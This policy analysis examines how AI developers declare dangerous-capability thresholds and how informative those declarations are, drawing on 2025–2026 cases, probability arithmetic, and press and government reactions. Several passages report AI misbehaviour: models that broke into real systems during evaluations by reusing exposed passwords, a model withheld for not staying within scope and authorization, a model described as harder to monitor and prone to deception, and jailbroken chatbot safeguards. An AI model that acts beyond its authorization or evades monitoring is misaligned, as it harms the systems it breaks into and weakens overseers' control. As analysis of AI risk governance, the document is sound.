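Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC linked the falling cost of these attacks to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. This resembles the harm covered by OpenAI's High threshold rather than the new kinds of threat covered by its Critical threshold.

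Some of the attackers may have used models covered by a declaration, since resellers can offer unauthorised access to closed models. But open models are at least part of the problem, and most of their developers have made no declaration.

A lack of known misuse would not show that a declared model was harmless. The safeguards might be working, attackers might prefer a model with fewer restrictions, or the victims might not know that AI was involved. For biological weapons, serious attempts are also so rare that a period without one is little evidence of safety. If such attempts normally happened once a decade and a model doubled that rate, the chance of seeing none in 18 months would fall only from about 86% to 74%.

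Known cases of misuse are also hard to interpret. The Decoder mentions a study of terrorist groups that got past commercial chatbots' safeguards to plan attacks. This shows that safeguards can fail, but it does not establish uplift, which depends on what the groups could have done without the chatbots.

The clearest real-world cases so far were accidents during testing. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models in the Hugging Face incident were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. These cases are evidence of what models can do when safeguards are weak, but they do not show how much the models would help a criminal.

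### False alarms and missed alarms

A careful company should expect many of its declarations to be wrong. If it makes a declaration whenever it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and most of its estimates are close to 10%, nearly nine in ten of its declarations will be about models that have not crossed it. One false alarm is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement. Outsiders could assess a company's record over many models if it published its probabilities, but companies generally leave them out of their declarations.

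In biology, the 2025 declarations look early. The laboratory trial suggests that the models available that summer gave novices modest practical help at most, although it does not rule out a larger effect. It also gives no sign that developers were wrong to place o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 below the relevant thresholds, since participants who could use these models still rarely finished the core tasks. The declarations may still have been useful, because they led the companies to build and test safeguards before more capable models arrived.

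In cybersecurity, the warnings about Mythos Preview and Astra fit the later evidence well. The warning about GPT-5.3-Codex is less certain, because outside testers disagreed about the model in February and have since moved on to stronger ones. Late warnings have been a bigger problem than early ones. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then exceeded the projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

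The summer's accidents are the most likely cases in which a developer should have declared a threshold crossed but didn't. They happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical and before Google said it could not rule out that a model had reached its cyber threshold. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The ratings may still have been correct, since most of the models broke in by simple methods. If they were, models can break into real systems while still below the levels that trigger the companies' strictest rules.

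A decisive test may never be possible for some thresholds. Nobody can ethically ask experts to build a new pathogen with a model's help, so judgements about novel biological weapons will still depend on partial exercises and expert opinion. On AI research, METR's estimate roughly agrees with Anthropic's declaration that progress has reached its threshold, but other researchers cannot examine much of the evidence behind it.

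## Credible warning or routine compliance: the cases compared

Nine statements between spring 2025 and November 2026 cover the main ways in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have warned about their own models.

| Case | Threshold | Strength of claim | Where published | Voluntary or required | Cost to the developer | Time to release | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Google's CCL for cyberattacks | Near | Model documents | Voluntary | A response plan | Already released | None found |
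| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's CBRN-3 | Cannot rule out | Separate report and system card | Voluntary | New classifiers and security controls | Same day | Trial of novices found little sign of a large effect |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's High for biology | Cannot rule out | System card | Voluntary | New monitors and account reviews | Same day | Indirect, from the same trial |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Google's CCL for CBRN weapons | Cannot rule out | Model card, page 19 | Voluntary | Usage limits and monitoring | Same day | None found; Google later ruled it out |
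| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI's High for cyberattacks | Cannot rule out | System card | Required if SB 53 covers the model | Monitoring and identity checks | Same day | Mixed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None | Large advance in hacking | Announcement and system card | Voluntary | No general sale | Nine weeks, to a comparable model | Supports the warning |
| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's Critical for cyberattacks | Cannot rule out, then reached | Two announcements, then system card | Probably voluntary until release | Partial pause, delay and costly monitoring | 27 days | Supports the rating |
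| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Google's CCLs for biological weapons and cyberattacks | Cannot rule out | Model card, safety report and article | Required if SB 53 covers the model | Safety cases and safeguards | Around release | None found |
| Anthropic's AI research, November 2026 | Twice the earlier pace of AI progress | Reached, based on expected progress | Securities filing | Required if it matters to investors | Legal liability, but no slowdown | Not tied to a release | METR broadly agrees, with much evidence redacted |

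None of the 2025 statements said that a model had reached a threshold. In most of the nine cases, the public heard about the danger only around the time the model became available, or later. The exceptions are Mythos Preview and Astra, whose developers gave their warnings while still holding the models back.

### When a declaration is informative

A declaration should change a listener's mind only if the developer is more likely to make it about a dangerous model than about a harmless one.

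Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a hypothetical developer's new model has crossed a threshold. The developer makes a declaration about 95% of models that have crossed and 10% of models that have not. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have crossed, and the developer declares 285 of them. It also declares 70 of the 700 that have not crossed. Of the 355 declarations, 285 are about models that have crossed, so a declaration should raise outsiders' estimate from 30% to about 80%.

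A more cautious developer might issue declarations for 60% of its safe models. It would then give 420 false alarms alongside 285 correct declarations, so a declaration would raise a listener's estimate of the chance that the model has crossed the threshold to only about 40%.

Caution makes a developer's warnings less informative but hardly affects how informative its silence is. The first developer stays silent about 15 dangerous models and 630 safe ones, so its silence lowers the probability of danger to about 2%. The more cautious developer stays silent about 15 dangerous models and 280 safe ones, so its silence lowers the probability to about 5%.

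A developer's silence lowers the probability that its model is dangerous only if the developer tests its models and usually declares the dangerous ones. If it never makes declarations, the probability stays at 30%. Outsiders could therefore learn something about the risk when Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4, but nothing when DeepSeek published no safety tests for R1.

Listeners also learn less from a declaration they already expect, such as a routine rating, even when it is accurate. If they start out 90% sure that a model is over the threshold, a declaration from the more cautious developer makes them only about 93% sure.

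A declaration is more credible when the developer accepts a loss that it would accept only if it believed the danger was real. This condition matters more than the size of the loss. A developer that has already built its safeguards can apply them to the next model at little expense, and it may even profit from restricting access if the restriction attracts customers.

Suppose that after making a declaration, the more cautious developer delays the release of half its dangerous models but only a tenth of its safe ones. A declaration with a delay then raises the listener's belief that the model is dangerous from the original 30% to about 77%, while a declaration without one lowers it slightly, to about 27%. A listener who knows that this developer delays models when it is seriously worried should therefore find a declaration made on the day of release mildly reassuring.

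### How the declarations compare

By this standard, Anthropic's declaration on Claude Opus 4 was informative mainly because the company did not make one about every model. It had cleared Sonnet 3.7 three months earlier and cleared Sonnet 4 on the same day. The protections are weaker evidence, because Anthropic had planned them in advance and would probably have spent most of the same money and effort on a model that turned out to be harmless.

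OpenAI's biology ratings were informative at first but have become nearly formulaic. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June for a life sciences model, says OpenAI is "treating this launch as High capability", as it did with GPT-5.5. Elsewhere, the card says the model's results met the High threshold. The first statement describes a precaution and the second a finding, so a reader who sees only one could misjudge how sure OpenAI is.

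Outsiders also cannot tell from a High rating for biology which safeguards a model has. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer advanced biology questions that its general models would refuse. It relies mainly on vetting the organisations that get access, and does not use automated monitors to block answers in real time. ChatGPT Agent had the same rating, but anyone who paid could use it, and monitors checked its answers.

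The cyber ratings have distinguished between models better. OpenAI rated Astra Critical but kept GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at High. Google had placed all its earlier models below the cyber CCL, but said it could not rule out that Argon had reached it. The statement on Argon was therefore probably informative, even though Google released the model without a long delay.

Astra's delay makes OpenAI's warning more credible, but two facts weaken this evidence. OpenAI was already slowing down for other reasons. In the days before the warning, staff member Michael Dalton told the Black Hat security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. The delay was also short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got access on 3 September and that paying ChatGPT users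 and developers would follow "in the coming days".

Third, OpenAI had something to gain. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was courting customers who wanted to use its models against cyberattacks, and that it regarded these sales as a critical source of revenue. Reserving Astra's strongest hacking abilities for selected defenders limited one market for the model, but it also advertised the model to these customers.

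Even so, OpenAI does not seem to approve every release automatically. In late September, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported the decision while industry leaders were warning about increasingly powerful AI.

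The decision was not a declaration, because the stated reason was the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous level of ability. It was still costlier than most declarations, although OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The decision also makes the earlier release of GPT-6 Astra somewhat more reassuring, because it shows that a model could fail the company's checks.

Anthropic's declaration on AI research is harder to classify, because the threat of lawsuits discourages the company from inventing such a claim, but investors might welcome the news. METR's assessment is therefore better evidence for the declaration than any harm Anthropic might suffer from making it.

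Overall, the warnings about Mythos Preview and Astra were the most informative when the companies made them. OpenAI's repeated High ratings for biology are the least informative, even if all are correct.

### Whether caution is worth a weaker signal

The best argument for frequent declarations is that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. In its 2025 forecast about biology, OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. It also acknowledged that its assessments depended on hard-to-test assumptions about weapons-making.

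Suppose a company believes that releasing a dangerous model without protection would be 20 times as bad as protecting a harmless one. It should then add safeguards whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above about 5%. If it makes a declaration each time, many will be false alarms. On this view, the main purpose of a declaration is to trigger safeguards, and it doesn't matter much if outsiders learn little from it.

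But outsiders also have decisions to make. A software maker may need to fix old code sooner, a DNA supplier may need to check orders more carefully, and a government may need to decide which models to test first. They cannot act on every warning if nearly every new model comes with one. OpenAI's High rating for biology, for example, did not show them that GPT-6.2 Astra was much better at virology questions than ChatGPT Agent.

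New rating levels can restore some of the lost information. OpenAI's first Critical rating distinguished Astra from the many models already rated High. This distinction will weaken if Critical becomes the normal rating for OpenAI's best models, and GPT-6.2 Astra is already rated Critical too.

The two aims conflict mainly because companies use one label for both. A developer could add safeguards when it thinks the chance of danger is 5%, and publish that estimate. This would protect people just as well, and a later estimate of 60% would stand out. Precaution is a good reason to add safeguards early, but it does not justify vague declarations.

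### What the press reported

News reports often made the declarations sound more certain than they were. Five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI rated the model High because it could potentially help a novice cause severe biological harm. The short article left out OpenAI's admission that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this, but quoted Transformer's complaint that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

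A warning that comes with a product launch also competes with the product for attention. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) began with OpenAI's claims that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models and came close to artificial general intelligence, and mentioned the Critical rating in the next paragraph. In August, when OpenAI had no product to launch, Axios had led with the possible Critical rating. Separate announcements therefore seem more likely to get a danger noticed, whatever the companies' reasons for making them.

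### What governments did

The warning about Mythos Preview had the clearest effect on policy. It led the Trump administration to speed up existing work on AI and cybersecurity, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and other officials discussed the model with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. They wanted more federal agencies to have access so they could look for flaws in their own networks.

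On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system under which companies can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that the system closely resembles a mandatory requirement Trump had revoked in January 2025. The day before the signing, the European Commission confirmed that it had reached its own agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos.

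The order tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set their own threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials thus took Anthropic's warning seriously but wanted to judge future models themselves rather than rely on developers' ratings. Since Anthropic had no cyber threshold, they were responding to its test results and the restricted release, not to a threshold declaration in the strict sense.

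The government intervened twice more in June, and no published source links either case to a company's rating. The Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an undisclosed security concern that later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak finding. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 following discussions with the administration. The source for both cases is a letter by five Democratic senators, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

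Members of Congress paid more attention to the Hugging Face incident than to the ratings. Three days after OpenAI's August warning about Astra, House members wrote to Altman about the incident and asked for more information (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the incident on 10 September. He called OpenAI leaders' decisions "reckless" and pointed to recent warnings about existential risk (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

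ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that lawmakers also seemed to be responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

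This pattern makes sense if people give more weight to evidence that would be damaging to fake. No company would stage a break-in at another firm to make its model look capable, and Coxon gave up a job to deliver a warning. A developer risks or gives up much less when it publishes a rating with a product launch.

Two senators did object to Astra itself. Richard Blumenthal complained in a letter that the model was "even less auditable and more prone to deception" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Chris Van Hollen came closest to treating the danger warning as a reason to act. He raised Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks and asked OpenAI to publish the risk standard it had used to approve the release, according to TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, a Chinese news report. He also wanted OpenAI to withdraw its models if it could not show that they were easy enough to monitor.

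OpenAI had disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Both senators focused on that weakness, which suggests that a specific admission about a safeguard may be more useful to legislators than a rating.

California has gone further than Congress. In *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*, Farrell (2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November, calling the company a "public nuisance" whose models pose cybersecurity risks. The suit followed the Hugging Face incident. The clearest legal use of a rating is still The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which has not led to a public official finding. The declarations have not persuaded President Trump, who has called the supposed threats to humanity a "hoax".

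The biology declarations had no traceable effect on policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* describes the first serious bipartisan bill to require DNA suppliers to screen orders. OpenAI had called for stronger screening in June 2025, when it predicted its High rating, but many biosecurity experts wanted it too. Nothing published shows that a company's rating influenced the bill.

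### What customers did

There appears to be no public example of a business dropping a model because of a danger rating. Warnings about hacking seem to have increased demand, because companies and government agencies wanted the same abilities for defence.

According to the five senators, the company that OpenAI's models had attacked used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because leading American models refused too many of its requests. Restricting a model because it is dangerous can therefore push defenders towards competitors' less restricted models.

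The senators worried that unpredictable government restrictions would have the same effect. They noted that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June. Other events may have contributed, and any investor reaction would have been to the shutdown, not to a declaration.

### Ways to make declarations more informative

The easiest improvement would be for developers to publish the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. METR suggested using percentages in Anthropic's staff survey because the lowest answer option was too broad. The phrase "cannot rule out" is also too broad, because outsiders cannot tell from it whether a company puts the chance at 15% or 85%.

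Companies could give a range if they object that such a number would look more precise than their evidence allows. A more serious difficulty is that nobody may ever learn whether a model had crossed the threshold, so outsiders could not check the accuracy of the company's estimates.

One solution is for developers to estimate something observable, such as the chance that novices using the model would be at least twice as likely to succeed in a laboratory trial like the one in 2025 than novices without it. Such trials are slow and need hundreds of participants, so researchers could check only a few estimates. Even so, the results would show whether a developer that regularly says 40% is roughly right or far too cautious.

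Deciding in advance which test results are worrying would make it harder for a company to adjust its standard after seeing a model's scores. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card contains two examples. In one test, the model must pick the single working protein out of five similar candidates, and OpenAI proposes 50% correct as the level of concern, compared with 20% for random guessing. In another, the model designs DNA sequences, and the level of concern is beating a freely available tool 80% of the time. The model fell well short of that level.

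Unlike the overall rating, these numbers show how close the model is to a worrying result. But each covers only a small part of the work needed to make a weapon. Fixed levels also go out of date as models improve, and a company may have good reasons to depart from them, as Anthropic did when it treated Opus 4's uplift as too close to its limit. The best rule would probably let a company depart from a fixed level if it published its reasons. Van Hollen would not have needed to ask for the standard behind Astra's release if OpenAI had published one in August.

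Clearer rules about who makes the decision would also help. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says that Google should explain who can block a release and what happens when its internal teams disagree. Google currently says it may involve outsiders "as needed", and the critique recommends specifying when, in what role and with what information. It also suggests that Google publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, as Anthropic does. Outsiders could judge a finding like the one on Argon much better if they knew that a named person had overruled an objection.

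The most ambitious proposals would give an outside body a role in the decision. Blumenthal has proposed that developers submit information to the US Energy Department before they deploy a model, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The five senators want Congress to create a public framework for assessing models. They asked the administration whether independent experts could take part in the government's testing, how a company could challenge a finding, and how officials would treat developers of comparable models consistently.

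Consistency is the strongest reason to have an outside body decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. SpaceXAI and OpenAI gave models with similar virology scores different ratings under their own rules. A single body applying one threshold could tell the public whether the models really differed. Unlike the developers, it would also have no product to sell.

An outside decision can be less informative than a developer's own statements. In June, the public learned that the government considered access to two Anthropic models a security risk, but the government did not publish its standard or its evidence. Outsiders had learned much more from Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview. The new federal testing process could have the same problem because its benchmark is classified. The process is also voluntary and covers only hacking.

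A government could publish the threshold, the model's result and its own confidence in that result while keeping the test questions secret. It would also need enough time with each model. The UK AI Security Institute could not finish its planned tests of Astra before the September release. An outside body in that position would have to either delay the model or admit that it, too, could not rule out the danger.
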